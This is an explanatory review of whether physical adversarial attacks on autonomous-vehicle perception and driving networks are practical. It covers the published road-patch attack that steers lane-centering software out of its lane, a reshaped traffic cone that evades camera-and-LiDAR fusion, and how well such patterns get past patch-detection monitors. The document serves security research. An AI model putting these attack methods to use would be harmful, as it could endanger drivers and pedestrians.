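# Judging whether attacks on autonomous vehicles are practical: stealthiness, physical reproducibility and end-to-end impact

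## How driving systems perceive, plan and steer, and how they are attacked

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving by turning readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. The perception part of this software works out what surrounds the car. It relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise things from large numbers of examples. Neural networks make odd mistakes, and since 2017 researchers have looked for ways to cause such mistakes in cars on purpose, for instance with stickers on a stop sign or a pattern on the road surface. Many of these attacks work on a computer, but it is harder to tell whether any would matter in traffic. That depends on whether people would notice the object, whether anybody can make it, whether its effect survives real sensors and changing conditions, and whether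 the car then drives wrongly. Following the evidence on these points requires a rough understanding of how the software gets from an image to the brakes.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

Most attack research assumes a modular design, in which separate programs form a chain and each uses the output of the one before. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving AI, divides the chain into perception, localization, prediction and planning. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also lists control.

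Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. The car moves about 70 centimetres between frames. Each frame reaches the software as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue.

An object detector, usually a neural network, takes this grid and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a label ("stop sign", "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes whose score is below a threshold. An attacker can therefore hide a stop sign by pushing its score below the threshold, without making the network mistake it for something else.

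The tracker then links boxes across frames, so that the software treats twenty detections a second as one sign getting nearer. A typical tracker accepts a new object only after several matching detections, and keeps an accepted object for some time after the detector loses it. If the detector misses a sign or reports a phantom in just one frame, the error therefore usually changes nothing.

Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. This is trivial for the sign but not for a cyclist nearing the same junction. Localization works out where the car is. The planner combines all this into a trajectory, which here ends with the car stopped before the line. The controller converts the trajectory into lateral commands for the steering and longitudinal commands for the accelerator and brakes, and the actuators (the motors and valves that move the wheels and press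 the brake pads) carry them out. As the car slows, the camera's view changes, and the system processes the next frame in the same way. Engineers call this a closed loop because what the vehicle does changes what its sensors record next.

### What the sensors contribute

A camera records colour and lettering but not distance, so software has to infer depth from the image. LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. This produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions, in which a second kind of detector can find cars and pedestrians by shape. Radar works similarly with radio waves and is good at measuring speed. The robotaxi operator Waymo uses all three. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it says that LiDAR captures precise geometry, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar works through the heavy rain,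 fog and dust that block a camera's view.

Combining data from several sensors is called sensor fusion, or multi-sensor fusion when the sensors are of different types. Fusion makes some attacks harder. A pattern that hides a parked van from the camera does not remove it from the LiDAR point cloud, and the software may trust the LiDAR. Fusion helps much less with a stop sign, because the sign's meaning is in its paint and LiDAR mostly detects a flat plate on a pole. Detailed maps may help with signs. Waymo's cars carry such maps, which the company treats as another input, and a permanent sign stays on the map even if the camera misses or misreads it. Temporary signs at roadworks do not have this safeguard.

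Manufacturers disagree about how much of this equipment a car needs. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticised that choice in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors miss. The results of testing an attack against one camera therefore apply much more closely to some cars than to others.

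### Driver assistance and driverless cars

It also matters whether a person is watching the road. The usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, and the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver within the limited area or conditions it was built for, and Level 5 would remove those limits. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride" in its chart *Levels of Automation*.

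The standard assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so one vehicle can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it steps in only briefly, but a car at any level may have it. If a test of an attack disables or omits this braking, the car has one fewer safeguard.

Level 2 cars far outnumber driverless ones. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), citing China's industry ministry, reports about 61 million passenger cars with Level 2 functions in China as of August 2026. Some 15 million of these can also follow a navigation route, changing lanes and taking ramps by themselves. The Level 2 share of new Chinese cars was 70.5%, according to Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide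 in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is also a Level 2 system, since it still required an attentive driver as of October 2026, according to Anews' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026).

An attack on a typical automated car has to get past the software and then past a driver who may brake. How much protection the driver gives is uncertain, because drivers can stop paying attention and SAE's levels describe only the role they are supposed to play. A robotaxi has nobody on board to brake, but it generally has more kinds of sensors and more internal checks.

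### Systems built as one network

Some driving systems replace the modular chain with an end-to-end system, a single trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering and pedal commands. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from early experiments such as ALVINN and Nvidia's DAVE-2, in which one network steered directly from sensor input, to designs such as UniAD. These later designs keep recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them together towards one goal. More recent systems build on vision-language models, which take in images and text and can describe or reason about a scene. Vision-language-action models also output driving actions.

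Industry no longer uses modular designs almost exclusively, as it did in 2022 when Shen and colleagues dismissed end-to-end driving as something for demonstrations. Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end networks, and Tesla used the phrase "end-to-end driving network" in the announcement of its November 2026 software, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). In China, the carmaker XPENG (2026) uses a vision-language-action model as the fast, real-time layer of its system. The supplier DeepRoute.ai is developing a model of the same kind with 40 billion parameters. Its press release *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) reported that its driving systems were in more than 250,000 production cars, though that total is not limited to cars running the new model. Gasgoo's *Unified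 Agent* (2026) called 2025 the industry's year of "end-to-end".

End-to-end driving has reached cars on sale, but it is hard to say what share of cars use it, partly because the line between end-to-end and modular systems has blurred. The Chinese ministry's figures also sort cars by what the system can do, not by how its makers built it. Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving because engineers cannot easily find out why such a system did what it did, but the design set out in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is hardly a traditional modular chain either. A fast module fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a shared decoder turns both outputs into predictions and a trajectory. A separate layer then checks the trajectory before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more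 similar than people think* finds this design close to how Tesla and Wayve describe their own systems.

The size of the new models also complicates attack testing. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* explains that Nvidia's model, an open vision-language-action model with 32 billion parameters, is meant for distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, before anything goes into a vehicle. A researcher who attacks the large public version is therefore testing a model that is related to the one in the car but different from it.

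### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, typically in a way that would not mislead a person. In the classic digital version the attacker starts from an image *x* that a model *f* handles correctly and looks for a small change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*.

The bound *ε* keeps the change faint. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 4 or 8 lets each value shift by at most a few per cent of the range. The attacker can find *δ* by computing how the model's error responds to each pixel, then shifting every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Each shift is tiny, but the effects add up across the hundreds of thousands of pixels in an image.

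A digital attack of this kind changes the image after the camera has taken it. In a car, this requires access to the vehicle's electronics, and an attacker with that access probably has simpler ways to do harm. A physical attack instead puts an adversarial object in the camera's view: a patch, sign, poster or three-dimensional shape designed to make a perception model err. The bound *ε* no longer applies, so the pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker is willing to risk, but the attacker cannot control individual pixels. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) distinguish a further class, physics-based attacks, which interfere with the sensor hardware, for example by using sound to disrupt a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Of the attacks Shen and colleagues surveyed, 63.0% altered the physical surroundings and 27.8% targeted the sensors. Changing an object's surface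 appearance was by far the most common method, accounting for half of all the attacks.

Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete design, including the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), and can compute the effect of every pixel exactly. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, but can build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that the target makes the same mistake. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial access, for example to the model's confidence scores but not its weights. In the 2022 survey, 66.7% of attacks were white-box, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box. Carmakers do not normally publish their weights, so the most common assumption in that literature was also the least realistic for an outsider. White-box tests are still useful for showing how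 badly a model can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could make it fail.

### The two gaps

Shen and colleagues gave names to the two places where a laboratory success can come to nothing. They call them semantic gaps.

The system-to-AI gap is the difference between what an attacker can do in the world and what reaches the model's input. An optimiser may specify a particular shade for a particular pixel, but the attacker can only paint the sign itself. How the sign appears in the image depends on the ink, the light, the camera, and the distance and angle, which change with every frame. The attacker also cannot change the sky behind the sign. The inverse-feature mapping problem is to work back from a successful change in the input to something a person could make or do, a step that purely digital attacks skip.

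The AI-to-system gap lies between the model's mistake and the vehicle's behaviour. If the detector misses a distant obstacle but detects it in time, the car still brakes as it should. The tracker can also compensate for detection errors. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack aimed only at the camera's object detector may succeed up to 98% of the time and still fail to affect tracking. If the tracker retains lost objects long enough, one correct detection in fifty may be enough to keep an object tracked. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point to an earlier study in which attacks on a model often failed to affect the vehicle's behaviour, largely because their designers had ignored factors such as the limits on acceleration and steering rate and the position of the sensors.

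Early opinion about the first of these gaps changed quickly. In 2017, Lu and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were no cause for worry in the object detectors of autonomous vehicles. Within a year, two other groups had fooled camera detectors with physical objects. Their results answered Lu's objection, but only for the detector's output. Most later studies also stopped at that output, and about a quarter of those in the 2022 survey examined what the vehicle did.

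End-to-end systems narrow the second gap, because the model's output is already a driving command, but they don't eliminate it. Sahu and colleagues tested two publicly released end-to-end research models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA, on a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They disturbed only the camera images and left the other sensors intact. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. In the worst case the score fell by 99%. Even intermittent disturbances caused catastrophic failures, whereas the tracker in the 98% estimate was far more tolerant of errors. But the researchers applied all the disturbances to the images in software, including those that stood for sound waves and electromagnetic interference, so the experiment tests how bad input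 affects driving and leaves open whether anyone at a roadside could produce that input.

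## What makes an attack practical

A roadside attack on an autonomous vehicle is practical only if it meets five conditions in addition to fooling a neural network. The attacker must be able to make the adversarial object and place it where cars will pass. The attack must take effect before anyone removes the object or a driver intervenes. The object must work through a real camera or LiDAR, and it must keep working from frame to frame as the car approaches. Finally, it must make the vehicle drive wrongly.

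### Why the conditions compound

Call the probabilities of meeting these conditions *p*₁ to *p*₅, where each one assumes that the attack has already met the conditions before it. The probability that the whole attack works is their product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

A hypothetical attack that passes each of the five steps with probability 0.8 succeeds only about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If road workers always clear the object away before a car arrives, *p*₃ is zero, so *P* is zero whatever the other four probabilities are.

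A high success rate at one step is therefore only an upper limit on *P*. If a patch gets through real sensors 98% of the time in a laboratory, and each of the other four steps has probability 0.5 (these numbers are again invented), the whole attack works about 6% of the time.

The steps also affect each other. A bolder pattern may fool the camera more often, which raises *p*₄, but attract more attention, which lowers *p*₃. Researchers who show people a faint pattern and test a bold one on a car cannot multiply the two results, because they come from different patterns.

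An attacker makes and places an object once, but many cars may pass it. If each car had a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure among 100 cars would be 63%. Real failures are not independent, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the success rate per object can be much higher than the success rate per car, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

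Few studies follow an attack through to its effect on the vehicle's behavior. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's surroundings and makes the vehicle violate its functional or safety requirements. Their database search returned 9,748 papers, which they cut to 1,125 by publication venue. Three reviewers then assessed the candidates, followed up references and ended with 21 papers. The venue filter probably removed some relevant work, but 21 is a small number for a field of this size.

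### The road patch and the traffic cone

Two attacks from 2020 and 2021 are useful examples because their designers tested more of the chain than was usual at the time.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes a car steer out of its lane. The patch targets automated lane centering, a Level 2 function that finds the lane lines in the camera image and steers midway between them. Its pattern bends the lines that the network detects, so the software follows a false curve.

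The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to be watching the road, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the edge of its lane before the driver could react. They allowed 2.5 seconds from the moment the attack took effect. In that time the car had to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. The 2.5 seconds come from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it.

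The software was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners could add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. Most of the tests used the lane-detection network from version 0.7.0, released in December 2019. It had about 3.8 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in some driving models that companies announced in 2026. The researchers built 80 scenarios from recorded drives and inserted patches 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long into the footage. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenarios and took less than a second on average.

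Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked vehicles that combine cameras with LiDAR, trying to make a car miss an obstacle and drive into it. Sensor fusion is supposed to prevent this, on the assumption that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Stickers work only on the camera, and researchers had used laser pulses to deceive LiDAR but had not tested them on the camera-based detectors in cars. Combining the two methods would require precise synchronisation. Cao and colleagues instead changed an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. One of their objects was a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken.

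They tested the fusion software in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, using three types of object and 100 recorded driving scenarios for each. The digital versions succeeded more than 91% of the time.

Both teams assumed a white-box attacker. They argue that someone could buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, as researchers at Tencent had done with Tesla's Autopilot, or could choose a target whose code is public. The assumption is fair for OpenPilot and Apollo, but a carmaker's closed system takes a great deal of work to reverse-engineer. Tencent's work in 2019 is not good evidence of how hard that is on a 2026 car.

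The attackers also need sensor recordings from the road they intend to use. For the patch, they need the car's steering geometry, which manufacturers publish, and a victim driving at the speed limit with at least five to nine seconds of clear road ahead. The researchers call this the most common situation for lane centering, but it would often not hold in dense traffic.

| | Road patch | Traffic cone |
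|---|---|---|
| Function attacked | Lane centering, Level 2 | Obstacle detection by camera and LiDAR, for Level 4 |
| Software | OpenPilot 0.7.0 (0.6.6 in simulation) | Baidu Apollo, Autoware.AI |
| Intended result | Car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds | Car hits an obstacle it has not detected |
| Making the object | Paper print at 1:12 scale | 3D print |
| Putting it in place | Estimate from videos of a repair product | Argument that cones are common on roads |
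| Nobody intervenes | Survey of 100 drivers | User study of the driver's view |
| Real sensors | Stationary dashcam facing a miniature road | LiDAR on a vehicle; camera and LiDAR in miniature |
| Vehicle drives wrongly | Simulation; trace injection in a Toyota Camry | Simulation with Apollo |

The road patch was thoroughly tested by the standards of its field, but no single patch went through all the tests in the table. The patches in the recorded footage were up to 36 metres long. The printed miniature represented a 12-metre patch, a length at which the digital attack had succeeded in only 66% of scenarios. The simulated patch was 70 metres long. The test on the real Camry used trace injection instead of a patch, feeding the car's software with attack outputs from the simulator. Multiplying the results along the row therefore does not give *P* for a particular object. Sato and colleagues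 acknowledge that they did not test the complete attack on a real vehicle, because they had no access to a private test site and OpenPilot would not engage on their car below about 45 km/h.

Both teams also had to explain why automatic emergency braking would not prevent a crash, and both cited a finding that it fails to do so 60% of the time. The article Sato and colleagues cite for this figure is about pedestrians, so it is weak evidence about barriers, trucks or cones. Their Camry test, in which the braking never activated, is better evidence, though it used only one car and cardboard obstacles.

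### Deployment effort

Most attack papers do not address the second condition, that the attacker must be able to get the object onto the road. A sheet 36 metres long would clearly be hard to lay in a live traffic lane. To make this difficulty measurable, Sato and colleagues divided the area into 15 pieces of 1.8 by 7.2 metres, a size they thought two people could handle, and tested how well the attack worked with only some of the pieces in place.

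| Pieces | Attack success rate (scenarios) | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 12 | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 8 | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 6 | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

Reducing the number of pieces from 15 to 8 nearly halves the work and lowers the success rate by about six percentage points. Removing two more lowers it by another 17.5 points. The attack also takes longer with fewer pieces, and with six it uses up almost two-thirds of the 2.5 seconds. An attacker would presumably choose about eight pieces, which still require about 100 square metres of printed material.

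The success rates come from recorded footage with digitally inserted pieces. The researchers estimated the effort at 5 to 10 seconds per piece after watching demonstration videos of a commercial road-repair product. The estimate includes no time for lining up the parts of the printed pattern with the lane and with each other, whereas a repair strip only has to roughly cover the crack. No one checked how long the pieces would stay flat, clean and in place under traffic.

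Dividing the patch may also make it more conspicuous. Sato, Shen and colleagues raise this possibility in *WIP*, a short 2021 workshop paper, and point out that their survey of drivers covered only the one-piece patch. If drivers do notice the divided patch more, the attacker would lose part of the advantage gained in placing it. The 93.8% is for the divided patch, whereas the survey's low rates of drivers taking over are for the one-piece patch.

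The cone seems much easier to deploy, since it is a single portable object and people expect to see cones on roads. But road crews routinely move and collect cones, which is a drawback for the attacker.

### Would an attacker use something simpler?

Suppose an attack meets all five conditions. It might still be irrelevant if the same person could get the same result with less trouble. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, illustrate the point with a photograph of a stop sign that has fallen over. Their main target was research on defending networks against faint changes to images, but the argument applies to adversarial objects as well. It can be set out in steps:

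1. An attacker wants a result on the road, such as a car running a stop sign. Whether a neural network misclassifies anything along the way is of no interest.
2. Among the methods that give this result, the attacker chooses the one that costs least in effort, money and risk.
3. Knocking the sign over, or putting a bag over it, gives the same result as an adversarial sticker, costs less and works more reliably.
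4. Real attackers will therefore not bother with the sticker, and defending against it does little for security.

The claim about cost and reliability is hard to dispute for stop signs. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the result does not depend on the light, the viewing angle or the model in the car. Gilmer and colleagues add that cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A sticker that hides a sign therefore does harm only if the car handles missing signs unsafely, and in that case the attacker could simply knock the sign over.

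Evidence from outside driving suggests that attackers choose the easiest method. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. (Gradients are the pixel-by-pixel calculations behind white-box attacks.) They also examined web pages that a company's commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of the 9,174 pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The fraudsters had blurred or cropped logos or changed the lettering of a company's name, and nothing suggested that anyone had used an optimiser.

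This evidence is incomplete because the sample contained only pages about which the detector was unsure, so a page that had fooled it completely would never have reached the researchers. They concede that nobody can tell for certain from a page how its maker produced it. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Phishing is also a business with thousands of attempts a day, whereas someone sabotaging cars may have quite different motives. However, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, says there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one.

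One reply is that the crude method has a somewhat different result. A fallen stop sign also endangers human drivers, and anyone who passes can report it. A sticker that deceives only software leaves the junction looking normal to people. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability or more time before discovery. These advantages matter to someone who wants to harm automated cars in particular or discredit their maker, but the number of such people is unknown.

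UC Irvine (2025) reports that some commercial sign-recognition systems store the locations of signs they have detected, which makes it harder to hide a sign with a sticker but easier to fake one. This favours the cruder method of hiding a sign by removing it, since the system cannot have stored a sign that was gone before the car arrived. For faking signs, it is less clear that stickers save effort. A researcher on the project says that making them takes only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer, but an ordinary copy of a stop sign would also be cheap.

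Sato and colleagues compared the road patch with a simpler attack, a plain white line drawn across the same area. They tried every combination of end points for the line in a grid and kept the best. Over 36 metres, the line succeeded in 53.75% of scenarios and the patch in 100%; over 12 metres, the figures were 2.5% and 66.25%. Optimising the patch therefore made the attack much more successful, even though the test favoured the line, since a real attacker would have to guess where to paint it.

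The adversarial cone has no equally obvious substitute. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, the car never hit the ordinary cone used as a benign control. A vandal could surely damage a car in other ways, but leaving a normal obstacle in the road does not make the car hit it.

Simple methods can also be attacks on perception. Tencent's researchers made Autopilot follow a false lane by putting plain white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study in which real cars stopped for flat images of people, because the designers had made the software cautious about human outlines. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who searches by trying random changes instead of computing gradients. So even if the objection is right about expensive optimised patterns, carmakers still have to worry about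 deceptive objects, and these examples suggest they should test the crude ones first.

Cost also depends on how often an attacker can reuse the work. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier, 2023) suggests that attacks on machine learning may scale better than breaking into computers one at a time. This applies only partly to physical objects, because an attacker can reuse a finished design against every car with the same software but still has to make and place each copy.

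Apruzzese and colleagues think it is legitimate to study powerful attackers, such as one with perfect knowledge, and equally reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first. They object that researchers rarely consider costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention economics at all.

Researchers who do measure what an attack requires may still measure the wrong thing. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used fewer queries than the third-placed entrant (320 against 608), but it consisted of two specialists who submitted their final answer on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The query counts leave out this difference in human work, just as the figure of 5 to 10 seconds per piece of road patch leaves out the skilled work of designing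 the pattern.

### Attack feasibility ratings

Carmakers have a formal method for comparing such costs. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, asks engineers to rate every attack path they identify. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the scale: feasibility is high if the attack takes little effort, then medium, low, and very low if it takes a very great effort. The standard offers three ways to arrive at a rating. The most relevant here scores five factors:

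- the time the attack takes, including the time to find the weakness
- the expertise it requires
- the knowledge of the target it requires
- the window of opportunity
- the equipment

The engineers score each of the five factors on a numerical scale and add the scores, as the software company No Magic explains in its manual.

The result rates the effort an attack would require, not its probability. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a vendor's guide to the standard, explains that this is because attackers take the path of least effort rather than acting at random. Gilmer and colleagues make the same assumption. An engineer comparing the sticker and the fallen sign as ways to make a car miss a stop sign would rate the fallen sign as far more feasible.

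The ratings add up five factors, so an easy factor can make up for a hard one, whereas in the chain of conditions a single impossible step reduces the whole product to zero. None of the five factors covers whether a printed pattern still fools the network through a camera, or whether the car then leaves its lane. An attack that is easy to attempt but does not work could therefore get a high rating unless someone had tested it first. It is also disputed whether the method suits cars. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) warn in *PSP Framework* that feasibility models taken from information technology may not fit the automotive sector.

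The five factors are nevertheless a useful check on the two attacks. Using eight pieces instead of 15 improves the road patch's window of opportunity but does not reduce the expertise required. The cone attack needs LiDAR recordings of the chosen road, which adds to the equipment. The knowledge factor varies most because it depends on the system being attacked. For OpenPilot or Apollo, this knowledge is almost effortless to obtain, since anyone can read the code. To attack a closed system, the attacker must first take a car apart and reconstruct its software, or rely on an attack developed on another model transferring to it. The same patch can therefore deserve a high rating for one car and a low rating for another.

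## What stealthiness means and how images are scored for it

When researchers argue that nobody will interfere with an attack in time, they usually call the object stealthy. This word can refer to several different properties, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Four properties with one name

An object is imperceptible if an observer can see no difference between the scene with it and the scene without it. It is inconspicuous if people can see it but pay it no attention. It is plausible if people notice it and take it for something ordinary. It is not acted on if, whatever people think of it, they do nothing that would spoil the attack, such as braking, taking the wheel, reporting the object or carrying it away.

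If nobody can perceive an object, nobody will suspect it or act on it. The other properties don't always occur together. A traffic cone is plausible on most roads, but cones are bright so that people notice them, and a driver who notices one will probably steer round it. A strange poster on a lamp post may puzzle everyone who passes and still hang there for months, because nobody thinks it is their job to take it down. In the chain of conditions, *p*₃ depends only on what people do, so an inconspicuous or plausible look raises it only to the extent that it keeps them from acting.

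The term "imperceptibility" applies mainly to digital attacks, and *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it that way. Other papers also apply it to physical objects. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) counts more natural-looking camouflage as an improvement in "imperceptibility metrics". *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks like its own as "imperceptible to human observers", although it uses a poster 60 centimetres across. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) says that some patterns "appear natural" but "still lack true stealthiness".

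Many papers offer no evidence for any of the four properties. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks. Twenty of the papers claimed their attack was natural or stealthy, and 11 of those reported no experiment to support the claim.

### Who is looking

All four properties also depend on the observer.

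| Observer | Typical view | Action that would spoil the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of the attacked car | A few seconds, from a moving car | Braking or taking the wheel |
| Pedestrian or resident | Close up, perhaps every day | Reporting or removing the object |
| Road crew | Close up, knowing what belongs there | Removing the object |
| Automated monitor | Every camera frame | Rejecting the detection or alerting someone |

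Sato and colleagues designed their road patch with more than one of these observers in mind. They allowed only shades of grey, kept the pattern darker than the lane lines and limited the share of the surface it could cover, so that it would pass for dirt. They also redrew the original lane lines on the patch, partly so that people would be less likely to have a legitimate reason to remove it.

Their evidence comes from a survey of drivers, but they also use it to draw conclusions about pedestrians. The last image shown to drivers had the patch about seven metres away, roughly a pedestrian's distance, and most drivers would not have taken over even then. This inference is weak because taking control of a car is a different decision from reporting an odd piece of road, and a pedestrian can stop, look closely and come back the next day. The survey also did not cover road workers, who might know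 whether anyone had scheduled a repair there. Pedestrians and road workers matter most for a robotaxi, which has no driver to alarm.

An automated monitor may react to different features than a person does. Ma and colleagues tried three programs that search camera images for adversarial patches and remove or mask them. The attack still succeeded in 83%, 58% and 44% of frames. The program that reduced it to 44% also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%, which makes it useless in a car. With the program that left it at 83%, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs. A fourth program, which checks whether an image's meaning fits the features the detector relied on, caught the pictures without text but missed those with text.

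### Qualification

Ma and colleagues add a requirement that they call qualification. Their attack makes sign-recognition software detect a particular traffic sign in a picture that lacks the features people use to recognize that sign, for instance a stop sign with a ghost in place of the lettering. If people also see a stop sign there, the object is just a forged sign, and the software has made no mistake that people don't also make. The researchers therefore asked participants whether each picture contained a real stop sign and whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life. They used the second answer to measure stealthiness.

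An attack image can score well on stealthiness because people take it for the real object. NDD, an earlier method, uses an image generator to make altered stop signs, and one version leaves the word STOP in the picture. Of the five attacks compared, this version looked the most ordinary, with 63% of participants expecting to see such a thing in daily life. But 68% thought it was a real stop sign, which is presumably why it looked so ordinary. Keeping the word also made the attack more effective. Averaged over eight object detectors, NDD succeeded in 45.8% of digitally composed images with the word and 15.3% without it. Judging only by stealthiness and success would therefore favor the version with the word, but since most people also see a real stop sign, it hardly counts as an attack on machine perception.

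For Ma and colleagues' own pictures, 21% of participants saw a real stop sign and 41% thought the picture likely in daily life. That is the best combination of the five, but most participants still did not find the picture ordinary.

Other attacks qualify in different ways. An attack meant to hide a stop sign from software must leave the sign visible to people, so putting a bag over it doesn't qualify. With the road patch, people must still be able to see where the lane really runs, which is another reason to redraw the lane lines on it. An object that doesn't qualify can still be dangerous. A forged stop sign, for example, may well stop a car, but it would stop human drivers too, so it shows little about weaknesses specific to the software.

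### Distances between images

Asking people takes time and money, and many papers calculate a score instead. The most common scores are the L*p* distances, which measure how far an altered image is from the original. If *δᵢ* is the change in pixel value *i*, then

- L1 = Σ|*δᵢ*|, the sum of all the changes
- L2 = √(Σ*δᵢ*²), which gives large changes extra weight
- L∞ = max|*δᵢ*|, the largest single change

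The bound *ε* in the definition of a digital adversarial example limits L∞. Some papers divide the sums by the number of pixels or rescale the values to between 0 and 1, so their figures are comparable only within one study.

Suppose three people each alter the same grey picture of a road surface, which is 200 by 200 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. The first brightens the whole picture by 2 levels. The second brightens only one 4-by-4-pixel square by 100 levels. The third brightens 16 separate pixels by 100 levels each.

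| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 pixels, 2 levels | 80,000 | 400 | 2 | Practically the same as the original |
| One square of 16 pixels, 100 levels | 1,600 | 400 | 100 | A bright spot on the road |
| 16 scattered pixels, 100 levels | 1,600 | 400 | 100 | Fine specks, like grit |

All three pictures have the same L2 distance from the original. L1 doesn't help, because it is by far the largest for the nearly invisible change. L∞ distinguishes the first picture from the other two, but no L*p* distance can distinguish the spot from the specks, because the formulas ignore where the changed pixels are.

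Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found the same problem with real observers. Participants gradually strengthened a change to a photograph until they could just see it. If L2 matched human vision, every kind of change to a given photograph would become visible at about the same L2 distance. On a picture of a macaw, the median distance at which people saw the change was about 1,049 for an adversarial pattern and 4,402 for an equal shift in every colour value. When the researchers altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, people noticed a median change of 62 levels if the values were scattered and 37 if they were around the eyes. At equal strength, these two changes have the same L*p* distance for every *p*, so changing *p* cannot solve the problem.

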